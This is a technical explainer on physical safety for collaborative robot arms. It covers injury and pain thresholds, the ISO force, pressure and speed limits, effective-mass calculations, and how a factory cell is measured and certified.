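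The difference determines how fast an arm may move near a hand that has room to recoil. Suppose tests show that a clamped finger tolerates 0.25 metres per second. A factor of two would then allow 0.5 for a free finger, and a factor of 20 would allow 5, well above any speed tested with the pendulum.

### Sliding contact

Hands rarely meet an edge exactly head-on. In February 2026 Kirschner and colleagues added 1,080 free impacts in which the edge struck the pig tissue and slid along it, coming in at 45 or 70 degrees to the skin and 1 to 2 metres per second.

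Sliding impacts were less harmful than perpendicular ones. They caused cuts, abrasions or tendon injuries in 11 percent of tests at 45 degrees and 19 percent at 70 degrees. Abrasions outnumbered cuts at 45 degrees, but cuts were four times as common as abrasions at 70 degrees. Sliding impacts needed more than twice as much energy as perpendicular ones to open the skin, probably because a slanted blow directs only part of its energy into the skin (half at 45 degrees). A limit based on perpendicular impacts should therefore cover sliding ones too, at least for hands and fingers. Kirschner and colleagues note that heavier body parts may behave differently.

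Energy also gave a clearer pattern than force, which showed no interpretable relationship with the injuries. The lowest energies at which sliding contact broke the skin were:

| Shape | Energy | Speed with an effective mass of 4 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed corner | 0.78 J | 0.62 m/s |
| Sheet | 1.10 J | 0.74 m/s |
| Wedge | 2.68 J | 1.16 m/s |

The speeds in the last column are calculated from the energies. The value for the pointed corner is particularly uncertain because even the gentlest impacts in the series, about 1.4 kg at 1 metre per second, or roughly 0.7 joules, sometimes cut the skin. The real threshold could therefore be lower than any energy tested, and Kirschner and colleagues call for more tests at lower energies.

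### Are dummies and pigs good enough?

One objection to these results is that none of the bodies belonged to a typical living worker. A car-crash dummy can't bleed or bruise, and it is designed for much faster impacts. Dead tissue doesn't bruise visibly either. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hamad, Nertinger and colleagues, 2023) points out that most of the cadavers in impact research came from older adults, and bones change with age. The DLR team warned that its figures for facial bones do not apply to children or elderly people.

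In the drop tests, the pointed corner cut pig skin at an average of about 500 newtons and chicken skin at about 80. Human skin on the back of the hand is around 2.3 mm thick, which is thicker than chicken skin and within the range for pigs. Slaughterhouses treat pig skin with heat, which makes it tougher.

Kirschner and colleagues accept much of this, but reply that only tests on human tissue can settle the matter, and that animal tests come first to keep the number of human specimens to a minimum. They also have a direct comparison with human bone. The sheet damaged the bones of pig claws at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 newtons, and an earlier study of cadaver fingers in car windows found that most fractures began between 1,011 and 2,129 newtons, though some fingers broke at forces as low as 291 newtons.

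The 2026 paper argues that the outer layer of skin is chemically and structurally similar in pigs and people, and that human injury thresholds are unlikely to be higher than pig thresholds because pig tissue is so robust. If an edge cuts a pig's foot at some speed, it would therefore probably cut a human hand too. But a speed that leaves the pig's foot uncut might still cut the hand, which a speed limit has to prevent. Until someone repeats the tests on human tissue, the pig data are more useful for ruling speeds out than for approving them.

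### Looking up a safe speed

An injury database can do more than inform a risk assessment. Haddadin, Haddadin and colleagues (2012), in *On Making Robots Understand Safety*, built one into the control of the arm. The result, known as the safe motion unit, works like a speed limit that changes as the arm moves:

1. The controller calculates the effective mass at the points on the arm that could hit someone, for the current pose and direction of movement.
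2. It selects the injury data for the shape at each point, such as a blunt housing or a sharp corner.
3. It reads off the highest speed that avoids the chosen injury at that effective mass.
4. If the planned movement is faster, it slows the arm down. It then repeats the calculation in the next control cycle.

If the edge of the arm's steel bracket behaves like the thin sheet, its kinetic energy must stay below 1.10 joules. The arm could then move at about 1.05 metres per second with an effective mass of 2 kg, and at about 0.52 with 8 kg. It has to halve its speed when it moves into a pose with four times the effective mass. A fixed speed limit would have to use the lower speed in every pose.

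Hamad and colleagues describe an extension of the unit to robots without a fixed base. But Thumm and colleagues, who propose a rival method based on energy limits, object that nobody knows the direction of a contact before the collision, so the controller may use the wrong effective mass in the lookup. For example, someone might touch the side of the gripper instead of the front. Another group suggested averaging the effective mass over all directions, but the average is too low for some of them.

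They also point out that the original method assumes the person is standing still. The injury data are based on the speed at which the two bodies meet, so a hand moving towards the arm increases the impact speed. If the unit slows the arm to 0.5 metres per second and a worker's hand comes towards it at 1.6, the two meet at 2.1 metres per second, with almost 18 times the energy of a collision at 0.5.

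Someone also has to decide which injury the unit should prevent. DLR's crash analysis mostly looked at broken bones, and the pig studies looked for broken skin. ISO's limits for blunt contact are based on pain and are lower still.

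## The pain study behind the force limits

Pain is easier to study in living people than broken bones or cut skin are, because a volunteer can stop the test as soon as it starts to hurt. A team at the University of Mainz measured how hard a machine can press on a person before it hurts. It tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, 40 of them metalworkers, and finished in 2014. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* gives the results, and its *Pain threshold map* describes the method.

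Vacuum mattresses and other supports held each volunteer still while a machine pushed a plunger against one of 29 points on the body. The plunger was 14 mm square, much narrower than a robot's housing, and had rounded edges. The force rose by 2 to 5 newtons per second, slowly enough for the volunteer to press a button when the pressure became painful. The machine recorded the force at that moment, and a film on the plunger measured how the pressure varied across its face.

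Pain thresholds varied widely among the volunteers. At the chewing muscle in the cheek, the median threshold was 15 newtons, but the most sensitive tenth had thresholds below 9 and the least sensitive tenth above 26. At the tip of the index finger, the median was 58 newtons, with the most sensitive tenth below 35 and the least sensitive tenth above 102. Men and metalworkers tolerated more force than the others, while age made little difference.

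### How pain became a limit

ISO used the Mainz data in ISO/TS 15066, its 2016 specification for shared workspaces. *Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019), a report on follow-up tests in Magdeburg, explains that ISO set each pressure limit at the 75th percentile of the thresholds. At that pressure, three out of four volunteers had already pressed the button. Most people would therefore feel slight pain at the limit, and many would feel it somewhat below.

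The force limits have a weaker basis. ISO estimated them from older literature and considers them preliminary, according to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022). The forces measured in Mainz would not have been suitable limits for a blunt robot anyway, because they were measured with a small plunger, which concentrates the load. ISO's force limit for the face is 65 newtons, two and a half times the force at which nine out of ten volunteers felt pain in the chewing muscle.

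A robot has to stay below both the pressure limit and the force limit. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide for companies that install such robots, explains that a padded arm can push hard while the pressure on the skin stays low, because the padding spreads the load. The force limit protects the deeper tissue and keeps the arm from knocking someone over.

For transient contact, ISO doubles the limits, except on the skull, forehead and face. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the force limits together with the stiffness and mass that ISO assigns to each body part. The pressure limits in the table come from Behrens and Pliske and vary with the exact point on the body.

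| Body region | Force, sustained | Force, transient | Pressure, sustained | Stiffness | Effective mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190–300 N/cm² | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120–170 N/cm² | 25 N/mm | 40 kg |
| Face | 65 N | 65 N | 110 N/cm² | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg |

Some of the masses look odd because they describe how much of the body resists the blow. ISO gives the thigh 75 kg, the mass of the whole body, because the leg can't move out of the way while the person is standing on it.

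On the back of the hand, a contact of about 0.74 square centimetres reaches the force limit of 140 newtons and the pressure limit of 190 newtons per square centimetre at the same time. A smaller contact reaches the pressure limit first, and a larger one reaches the force limit first. Zanella and colleagues write that doubling the contact area from 1 to 2 square centimetres lets the robot move twice as fast, but this holds only while pressure is the tighter limit. At 2 square centimetres, the pressure limit for the back of the hand would allow 380 newtons, far above the force limit.

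### From a force limit to a speed limit

It is much easier to control an arm's speed before a collision than the force during it, so ISO converts the force limit into a speed limit. The conversion uses the collision model introduced at the beginning, in which a spring connects the robot's mass m_R to the body part's mass m_H.

1. The robot arrives at speed v and the body part is at rest. The flesh compresses until both move at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so that shared speed is v × m_R / (m_R + m_H).
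2. The robot's kinetic energy before contact was ½ × m_R × v². At the shared speed, the two masses together have less. The difference works out as ½ × m × v², where 1/m = 1/m_R + 1/m_H.
3. The compressed flesh holds the missing energy. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores F² / (2k).
4. Setting the two energies equal and solving for the speed gives v = F / √(k × m).

ISO's derivation assumes that the robot and the body part do not bounce off each other. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary because the force peaks before any rebound begins.

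Suppose the arm at the assembly bench has an effective mass of 8 kg and hits the worker's hand, which has an effective mass of 0.6 kg. If the hand is hanging in the air, the reduced mass m is given by 1/m = 1/8 + 1/0.6, so m is 0.56 kg. With a force limit of 280 newtons and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, the highest permissible speed is about 1.4 metres per second. If the hand is lying on the housing, m is the full 8 kg, as for any clamped body part, and the highest permissible speed falls to 0.36 metres per second.

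The same calculation for the other two regions gives:

| Body region | Force limit | Speed limit, free | Speed limit, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 280 N | 1.37 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
| Chest | 280 N | 0.69 m/s | 0.63 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 0.14 m/s | 0.08 m/s |

Clamping makes little difference to the chest, because the chest, at 40 kg, is already so much heavier than the arm that it hardly recoils. The face has by far the lowest limit, and an arm that might hit any part of the body has to respect that limit everywhere. For a Franka arm without a gripper, which has an effective mass of 5.5 kg by ISO's estimate, Zanella and colleagues calculate a speed limit of 0.15 metres per second, or 0.10 if clamping is possible. DGUV therefore advises designers to lay out the workspace so that the robot can't reach anyone's head.

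The speed figure for a clamped hand is based on 280 newtons because the initial impact lasts well under half a second. DGUV's guide applies the transient limit to the force peak from that impact and the sustained limit to any force that remains afterwards. Zanella and colleagues are more cautious and use 140 newtons for the whole clamped contact, which halves the speed to 0.18 metres per second.

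ISO's definitions allow both readings and a much more dangerous one. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) point out that ISO/TS 15066 first defines transient contact by whether the body part can recoil and later adds that the contact is short. A brief blow to a clamped hand meets only the second condition. Someone who classes it as transient might leave the hand's mass of 0.6 kg in the formula and get an allowed speed of 1.37 metres per second. When the hand is correctly treated as clamped, the same formula predicts a peak force of about 1,060 newtons at that speed, almost four times the limit.

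### Is 0.25 metres per second safe?

ISO and OSHA use a reduced speed of 250 mm per second for work inside a robot cell. That speed gives people time to step back, but it isn't a general rule for safe speed, because someone whose hand is already against the housing can't use that time.

Rearranging the formula gives the highest effective mass an arm can have without exceeding a force limit: m = F² / (k × v²). For a clamped hand at 0.25 metres per second, this is 16.7 kg with the 280-newton limit and 4.2 kg with the more cautious 140 newtons. The KUKA KR6 in DLR's crash analysis had an effective mass of 67 kg, so at that speed it would press on a clamped hand with a peak force of about 560 newtons.

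The limit for the face is even easier to exceed. At 0.25 metres per second, a blow with an effective mass of 1.1 kg is enough, even though the head is free to move.

But for a hand that is free to move, the rule is too strict. The 8 kg arm could move more than five times as fast without exceeding ISO's limit.

### How heavy the arm feels

All of these speeds depend on the robot's effective mass, which ISO estimates as half the mass of the moving parts plus the payload, including the gripper. The estimate is the same in every pose. A more exact method calculates the effective mass for a given pose and a given direction of push:

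m_u = 1 / (uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

Here u is the direction of the push, M describes the inertia of the joints, and J converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. Read from right to left, the formula gives the effect of a one-newton push on the arm. Jᵀ turns the push into a torque at each joint, M⁻¹ turns those torques into joint accelerations, and J turns those into the acceleration of the contact point. The effective mass is the push divided by that acceleration.

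A simplified arm shows how much the effective mass can vary. Suppose it has 4 kg at the elbow, a 2 kg gripper at the end, and weightless links. ISO's estimate of the effective mass is 4/2 + 2 = 4 kg. If someone pushes the gripper sideways, across the forearm, only the gripper moves at first, so the effective mass is 2 kg. If they push along the forearm, the elbow has to move too, and the effective mass is 2 + 4/sin²θ kg, where θ is the angle by which the elbow is bent.

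| Direction of push | Effective mass | Peak force on a clamped hand at ISO's speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Across the forearm | 2 kg | 198 N |
| Along the forearm, elbow bent 90° | 6 kg | 343 N |
| Along the forearm, elbow bent 30° | 18 kg | 594 N |

The last column assumes that the arm moves at 0.51 metres per second, the speed that ISO's estimate of 4 kg would permit. As the arm straightens further, the effective mass grows without limit.

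The estimate is therefore unsafe when the true effective mass is higher, which happens mainly when the arm is nearly straight and moving along its own length. The error matters most for clamped body parts. For a free hand, raising the effective mass from 4 kg to 18 kg increases the peak force by only about 6 percent, because the calculated force depends mostly on the hand's small mass.

In many other poses, ISO's mass estimate is too high. For a Franka arm, Kirschner and colleagues put ISO's estimate at 5.5 kg and the pose-dependent value at 2.9 kg. They also tested whether the pose-dependent value predicts forces better. They drove four commercial arms into a gauge with a spring as stiff as a hand, at 0.28 to 0.40 metres per second, slightly below the limit the formula gives for a clamped hand with ISO's mass estimate. The force still exceeded 280 newtons in five of the eight tests, and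 the highest reading was 427 newtons.

Using the pose-dependent mass raised the Franka arm's speed limit to 0.55 metres per second. At that speed, the force reached 347 newtons in one position and 413 in another, so the limit was less safe even though the mass was more exact.

A likely reason is that the formula treats the arm as a mass that coasts into the hand, but the motors may keep pushing until the controller has detected the contact and stopped the arm. Overestimating the mass can hide part of this error. Kirschner and colleagues advise against using the formula for blows to a clamped body part and recommend measuring the force, which certifying a robot requires anyway. For the back, the formula mostly predicted more force than they measured, so using it would slow the arm unnecessarily.

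### Keeping an arm below its limit

The most direct method is to slow the arm along its planned path wherever it would exceed the limit. DLR's safe motion unit does this with injury data, and the same scheme works with pain limits. Some versions also relax the limit when the nearest person is farther away. An arm with more joints than its task needs can also shift its elbow into a pose with a lower effective mass while the gripper stays on course, which allows a higher speed.

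Another method is impedance control, in which the motors imitate a spring and a damper so that the arm gives way when someone pushes it. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi also make the arm respond as if it were lighter. They enter the lower mass in ISO's formula, which then permits a higher speed. In their simulations of a three-joint arm and a Franka arm, their method was faster than conventional control and still met the limits.

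This argument is doubtful for a hand. With an effective mass of 8 kg, the force peaks about 4 milliseconds after first touch on a free hand and about 16 milliseconds after on a clamped one. DLR's crash tests showed that a controller can do little in a few milliseconds, even with a sensor at the point of impact. During that time the arm keeps its real mass, whatever mass its software imitates. Yielding is more useful on soft parts of the body such as the abdomen, where the force peaks after about 40 milliseconds, and for limiting the sustained force after the initial impact.

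A third approach is to limit the arm's kinetic energy. When pressed with a force of 280 newtons, the flesh of the hand stores 0.52 joules, about the energy of a 100-gram apple that has fallen half a metre. If the hand is clamped, the arm may have no more kinetic energy than this. If the hand is free to move, the arm may have up to 7.5 joules, because the flesh absorbs only a small part of that before the hand is moving as fast as the arm.

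The controller can enforce such a budget with an energy tank, a running account in software. The tank starts with a fixed amount of energy, and every command that would add energy to the arm draws on it. Once the tank is empty, the software blocks such commands. In the simplest version, the motors can never give the arm more energy than the tank held at the start. More elaborate versions refill the tank when the arm brakes, and some also count the energy a person adds by pushing the arm.

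If the tank is too small, the robot stops halfway through its task, but if it is too large, it offers no real protection because the arm can release a great deal of energy at once. Zanella and colleagues criticise researchers for often treating passivity as proof of safety. Passivity means that the robot can't generate energy without bound, and a tank of any finite size guarantees it. They also object to papers that always apply the clamped budget, because it slows the robot even where nothing could trap anyone. At the assembly bench, though, the housing is right behind the worker's hand, so the smaller, clamped budget is the right one.

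Even a correct energy limit isn't enough, because an arm that presses slowly has almost no kinetic energy but can still exert a large force. The controller therefore also needs a limit on force or torque. Some designs limit power as well, so that the arm can't release its energy too suddenly. According to Zanella and colleagues, one recent design can hold either energy or power tightly to a set maximum, but not both.

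### Does doubling the limits work for impacts?

The Mainz tests only used slow pressing, but a robot usually strikes first. ISO accounted for this by doubling the limits for transient contact. Behrens, Pliske and their colleagues tested that factor on 112 volunteers at 28 points on the body. They pressed slowly with a machine like the one in Mainz, and struck the volunteers with a pendulum weighing roughly 6 or 16 kg. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so they couldn't tense their muscles in advance. The pendulum swung a little faster each time until the volunteer said "stop".

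The table compares their results for a blunt contact with ISO's limits, using the 75th percentile as ISO does.

| Point on the body | Slow pressing | Impact | Ratio | ISO's limits (sustained / transient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tip of the index finger | 160 N | 410 N | 2.6 | 140 N / 280 N |
| Back of the hand | 140 N | 250 N | 1.8 | 140 N / 280 N |
| Breastbone | 90 N | 110 N | 1.2 | 140 N / 280 N |
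| Chewing muscle | 50 N | 70 N | 1.4 | 65 N / 65 N |

The ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.8 across the body. Doubling is about right for the hand but far too generous for the breastbone, where ISO allows more than two and a half times the force that the pendulum tests support. A limit of 110 newtons would cut the 8 kg arm's permissible speed towards a free chest from 0.69 to 0.27 metres per second.

The new chest figure is tentative. The pendulum's blunt end was a foam disc only 30 mm across, and a broader surface might hurt less at the same force. Only 20 volunteers took part in the chest impacts, and the team had to strap them in place, so the tests did not quite reproduce a free collision. But ISO's figure comes from a literature survey, and no experiment on this scale supports it.

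The *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022) from IFA, DGUV's research institute, uses the newer data and allows 250 newtons on the back of the hand in its worked example. But Zanella and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 adopted the 2016 limits unchanged.

The pressure limits are in dispute too. Behrens and Pliske repeated the Mainz tests on 11 volunteers with the same plunger. Pain began at similar forces, but at much lower pressures wherever soft tissue covers the bone. On the palm, the Mainz data give a limit of 260 newtons per square centimetre and the repeat gives 70. Park and colleagues, who tested 90 men in South Korea, also found lower pressures than the Mainz tests had.

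The measuring film may explain part of the difference because it did not cover the plunger's rounded corners, and both German teams had to fill the gaps with estimates. Behrens and Pliske conclude that the Mainz limits do not represent people's actual pain thresholds. Eleven people is a small sample, but the agreement with the Korean data makes it likely that ISO's pressure limits are too high for soft tissue. This affects narrow contacts most, such as the rounded corner of a gripper.

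### Pain or injury

One criticism of the limits is that they are too strict. DGUV regards slight pain as an unpleasant strain, not an injury, and robot safety is meant to prevent injuries. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising and swelling begin at about three times the force at which pain begins. Since the permissible speed is proportional to the force, a limit based on bruising would let the 8 kg arm move towards a clamped hand at about 1.1 metres per second instead of 0.36.

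The force limits are based on pain mostly because there is no better measure. Data on mild injuries in living people are scarce, because most injury research uses cadavers, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents. Pain usually begins well before damage, so limits based on it leave a safety margin. In Mainz, 10 of the 100 volunteers still developed small bruises on the pelvis, thigh or calf after the second round of tests began, even though they could stop each test as soon as it hurt. There were only 16 bruises in 12,047 measurements, and repeated pressing on the same spot may have contributed.

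A limit based on pain makes sense where a worker might touch the robot several times a day, since nobody should have to accept regular bruises. A higher limit could be reasonable for contact with a blunt surface that might happen once in several years. Neither limit covers sharp tools, which can cut skin at forces that would hardly hurt if a blunt surface applied them.

### Who was missing from the tests

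Doctors screened the Magdeburg volunteers and excluded anyone with a condition that might cause complications. The Mainz study also tested only healthy people, and DGUV warns that the results do not readily apply to people who are ill. Someone who takes blood thinners may bruise more easily, and someone with nerve damage may not notice pain in time to pull away.

The limits also protect some healthy workers better than others. Behrens and colleagues found that men and women have different pain thresholds in some regions of the body, and they calculated their limits for a workforce that is 70 percent male. In regions where women are more sensitive, those limits are too high for the average woman.

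None of these studies included children. The Mainz study tested nobody under 18, and the Magdeburg study accepted only people of working age, which starts at 16 in Germany. In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, Han and colleagues (2024) measured pain from impacts directly, but on 37 adults aged 19 to 32. A specification for factories doesn't need data on children, but robots now also play chess with children and dance in shopping malls.

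Scaling the adult limits down by body size wouldn't make them right for children, because a child's pain threshold, tissue stiffness and effective mass may all differ from an adult's, and each enters the speed formula separately. A gripper moving just above a table is level with an adult's hand but may be level with a small child's face. Even with the adult figures, using the limit for the face instead of the hand would cut the 8 kg arm's speed limit for free contact from 1.37 to 0.14 metres per second.

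## Certifying a collaborative arm in a factory

A force limit protects a worker only if someone checks that the arm stays below it while doing its actual job. Suppose a company wants an arm to load metal blanks into a milling machine while a worker at the next table inspects the finished parts. The arm is a Universal Robots UR10e, and its moving parts weigh about 22 kg. The company hires an integrator, a firm that combines the arm, gripper, program and safety devices into a working cell. The worker sometimes has to reach across the arm's path, so the integrator leaves out the fence and relies on power and force limiting.

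### Separate rules for the arm and the cell

The integrator works mainly from ISO 10218, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, which ISO revised in February 2025 for the first time since 2011. Part 1 covers the arm and its controller, which together count as an incomplete machine. Part 2 covers the finished application, which ISO defines as the arm with its gripper, the workpieces, the task program and any supporting equipment. An application together with its safeguards is a robot cell. Nelson Shea (2025), who works for Universal Robots and led the introduction of ISO/TS 15066, points out in *Warning! Explicit Content* that the safeguards need not include a fence.

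Part 2 now includes most of that specification. ISO marks the annex containing the force and pressure limits as informative, meaning it offers guidance. The annex on separation distances, for arms that stop before anyone reaches them, is binding.

Part 1, like Part 2, no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". ISO instead defines a collaborative task as the portion of the robot's sequence in which the application and a person are in the same safeguarded space. In the milling cell, fetching a blank from the tray is collaborative, but placing it inside the machine may not be. If the same UR10e were installed in a fenced welding cell, none of its work would be collaborative. RIA (2018), the American robot industry's trade association at the time, had already warned that an arm with power and force limiting is not safe "out of the box".

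Both parts apply only to workplaces where everyone present is a working adult, so they would not cover the chess tournament in Moscow or the shopping mall in Shaanxi.

### Listing the possible contacts

The integrator begins with a risk assessment, which has to cover foreseeable misuse as well as normal work. DGUV's guide for installers suggests considering what people do around a machine, such as reaching in by reflex, leaning over to watch, clearing a fault or picking up a fallen part.

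For each possible contact, the integrator then decides what kind it would be. ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications* (2023), a specification for contact measurements known as ISO/PAS 5672, distinguishes four types:

| Type | Can the body part recoil? | How the force develops | Example in the milling cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | Yes | Rises slowly, then levels off | The arm slowly nudges the worker's shoulder |
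| Impact | Yes | Rises and falls quickly | The arm swings into the worker's upper arm |
| Pinch | No | Rises slowly, then stays constant | The gripper slowly presses a hand against the tray |
| Crush | No | Peaks quickly, then stays constant | The gripper comes down fast on a hand in the tray |

A push normally needs no measurement because the person can easily step away. The other three types of contact must be measured unless the risk assessment gives a reason to skip them. ISO counts a body part as free only if the nearest fixed object is at least 500 mm away. Few places next to a milling machine meet that condition, so the integrator has to treat most contacts there as clamped.

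The layout may need to change to prevent some contacts. DGUV requires the head to be kept out of the arm's reach and prohibits any contact with the eyes or larynx. A trapped person also needs a way to get free, such as a switch that releases the arm's brakes.

The scope of ISO's measurement specification excludes friction, shearing, and methods for identifying which contacts to test. If the integrator overlooks the gap between the robot's elbow and the machine's open door, nobody will measure the force there, and the cell can pass every test even though it could trap a person's arm in that gap.

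### Two classes of robot

Until 2025, the standard made the same demands on every industrial robot, whatever its size. Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, explain that a Class I robot must meet all of these conditions:

- Its moving parts weigh no more than 10 kg.
- Its tool cannot move faster than 250 mm per second.
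- It cannot exert a force of more than 50 newtons.

These figures describe what the arm can physically do, so a stronger arm remains in Class II even if software limits it to 250 mm per second. The UR10e is in Class II by weight alone, and so is the lighter Franka arm, at about 11 kg.

Ferraro and colleagues at INAIL, the Italian institute for insurance against workplace accidents, write that a force of 50 newtons and the resulting pressure of 100 newtons per square centimetre are below the pain limits for every part of the body. This is correct for ISO's limits, which are 65 newtons and 110 newtons per square centimetre for the face. But half of the volunteers in Mainz felt pain in the chewing muscle at 15 newtons or less, so a Class I arm could still hurt someone's face. The class also depends only on the arm, so a Class I arm holding a scalpel is still Class I.

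The pressure figure assumes the force acts on half a square centimetre. Ferraro and colleagues found that the standard's test method gives this area in one place and a full square centimetre in another, and they ask for clarification.

### More safety functions, with different levels

A robot's class determines how reliable its safety functions must be. Class I requires only performance level b, while Class II still requires level d. The older standard also required a design that keeps working after any single fault, usually with two independent channels. According to Ferraro and colleagues, a manufacturer can now use a single channel that the system tests regularly, if it has fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 2.3 million hours.

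The lower requirement for Class I can leave the integrator with extra work. Suppose a protective stop runs through the robot, at level b, and then through the gripper, at level c. Without more detailed failure data, the two together can be rated no higher than level b. If the risk assessment calls for level d, the integrator has to improve the weak part or add a separate device.

The 2011 edition of Part 1 required only a few safety functions, and the new one requires more than 20, according to Nelson Shea. Part 2 lists the functions of a whole application and gives each a default level. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* includes these examples:

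| Safety function | What it does | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stops all hazardous movement when someone presses a button | c |
| Protective stop | Stops hazardous movement when a protective device triggers it | d |
| Reduced speed | Keeps the arm at or below 250 mm per second | d |
| Enabling function | Stops the arm when a technician lets go of a hand-held switch | d |

The emergency stop probably has a lower level because it is a backup that depends on someone reacting in time. An integrator can use a level other than the default after a more thorough risk assessment, which also means more paperwork. IBF Solutions calls the list of functions informative (not binding), although ISO's table of contents marks the annex on the functions' performance as binding.

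For a cell without a fence, DGUV considers it normally necessary to monitor the arm's force or torque, its speed, and its position. Speed is monitored because the arm needs time to stop after the force limit triggers, and monitoring position keeps the arm away from the worker's head.

### Measuring a contact

The integrator now has to show that the real arm stays below the limits. The measuring instrument is a force sensor behind a spring that imitates the stiffness of a body part, sometimes with a layer of padding. According to DGUV, the spring for a hand has a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and no padding, while the spring for the abdomen has a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre and 21 mm of padding. A pressure sensor or film covers the contact surface.

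ISO's procedure, together with DGUV's advice, goes roughly like this for a hand in the tray:

1. The integrator fixes the instrument rigidly where the hand would be.
2. The pressure sensor goes on whichever surface has the sharpest curve. That may be the gripper, the metal blank or the edge of the tray.
3. The integrator switches off every limit that is not a safety function, or assumes the worst case. If the program moves the arm at 0.2 metres per second but the safety function would allow 0.5, the test has to run at 0.5.
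4. The arm drives into the instrument, which records the force at least 1,000 times per second. A filter then removes vibrations above about 100 hertz.
5. The integrator compares the results with the limits, and documents them.
6. If a value is too high, the integrator changes the arm's settings or the design and repeats the whole procedure.

In a crush test, the force peaks and then settles to a steady value. For a hand, the peak must stay below 280 newtons and the steady force below 140. Pressure has its own peak and steady limits, and exceeding any of the four fails the test. Colour-changing pressure film cannot separate the two phases, because it records only the highest pressure at each spot. If that reading is below the steady limit, the arm meets both pressure limits. A higher reading does not show whether the pressure came from the initial impact or the pressing afterwards.

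DGUV notes that pressure is usually the deciding factor when a hand or forearm gets trapped, because tools and workpieces have edges. Slowing the arm may not be enough, and the integrator may have to round or pad the gripper's corners or change how it holds the blank.

The measured force also depends on where in the workspace the arm hits the instrument. In tests that Kirschner and colleagues ran with a hand-like spring, the UR10e moved at 0.28 metres per second and produced a peak force of 230 newtons at one point and 316 newtons at another, 20 cm closer to the robot's base. Only the first measurement would pass. The other three arms they tested also hit harder closer to the base, by 27 to 46 percent. An integrator who measured only the easiest point to reach could approve a cell that exceeds the limit nearby.

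Free contacts are harder to measure because a fixed instrument can't recoil as a hand does. The collision formula predicts that a fixed instrument would show more than four times the real peak force between a UR10e and a free hand. ISO therefore offers a choice between an instrument with a movable measuring unit and a fixed one whose readings are converted. DGUV's older guide uses a fixed instrument even for free contacts so that the results are reproducible. This overstates the force, which is cautious but can mean running the arm much more slowly.

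The European research project COVR also published protocols for both situations, *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object* and *Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object* (2021). Fraunhofer IFF's *New ISO Standard for Testing the Forces of Cobot Collisions* describes how the institute and its partners then developed the ISO specification.

### Five readings of one rule

Before ISO published that procedure, integrators had to decide for themselves how to treat a short blow to a clamped hand, because the definitions in ISO/TS 15066 were inconsistent. Kirschner and colleagues worked out five ways to do the risk assessment. The table applies them to a clamped hand, using the UR10e unless otherwise noted. The speeds for readings C and D are estimates, made by scaling the 316-newton measurement down to each limit.

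| Reading | How the integrator sets the speed | Speed | Peak force |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Formula for transient contact, with a hand of 0.6 kg | 1.25 m/s | More than 500 N expected |
| B1 | The same formula, with a hand that cannot move | 0.28 m/s | 230–316 N measured |
| B2 | As B1, with the arm's pose-dependent mass (Franka arm only) | 0.55 m/s | 347–413 N measured |
| C | Measurement, with the sustained limit of 140 N | about 0.12 m/s | 140 N |
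| D | Measurement, with the transient limit of 280 N | about 0.25 m/s | 280 N |

Kirschner and colleagues did not test reading A because they expected the force to exceed the 500 newtons their instrument could take. Reading A is plausible, though. They quote a white paper from the testing company TÜV Austria that describes transient contact as lasting at most half a second, after which the person can withdraw. A robot that detects a collision and backs off at once would fit that description even if the hand was trapped.

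The choice of reading affects productivity as well as safety. The UR10e would need 0.4 seconds to move half a metre under reading A, 2 seconds under D and 4 seconds under C. DGUV's method matches D for the initial peak. D seems the most sensible reading, since the limits describe how long a force acts and the fixed instrument already accounts for the clamping.

Kirschner and colleagues recommended separate terms for the two questions, with the body part described as constrained or unconstrained and the force as dynamic or quasi-static. The 2023 ISO specification uses the same distinctions to define its four types of contact. IBF Solutions' account of the 2025 standard, updated in September 2026, still describes quasi-static contact as clamped and transient contact as free. An integrator who relies on that account could repeat the earlier mistake.

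### How well measurements repeat

Two careful teams following the same procedure may get different results because their instruments can differ. DGUV's *Analysis of force/pressure measuring instruments*, a project on evaluating power- and force-limited robots uniformly, led to changes in one of the COVR protocols.

Instruments within the permitted tolerances can still give considerably different readings. The final draft of ISO's specification recommends a sensor range at least 20 percent above the highest limit. For calibration, a machine presses on the instrument at 1 mm per second and records force to within 1 newton and deformation to within 0.1 mm. In the range that matters most, the spring must have at least 75 percent of the reference stiffness. According to the collision formula, a spring with 75 percent of that stiffness lowers the peak force by about 13 percent, so the instrument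 could show 280 newtons where one with the reference stiffness would show 323. A spring that is too stiff makes the reading too high, which is safe but slows the arm unnecessarily.

In practice, the spring may matter less than the formula suggests. DGUV reports that swapping springs changed the measured force only slightly, and it allows integrators to use the 75-newton spring for the whole body if the arm can't reach the head or neck. This may be because DGUV was mostly concerned with clamping, where the motors keep pushing after the impact. *Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices* also lists motor force as a factor in clamping, and effective mass and speed as factors in free impacts.

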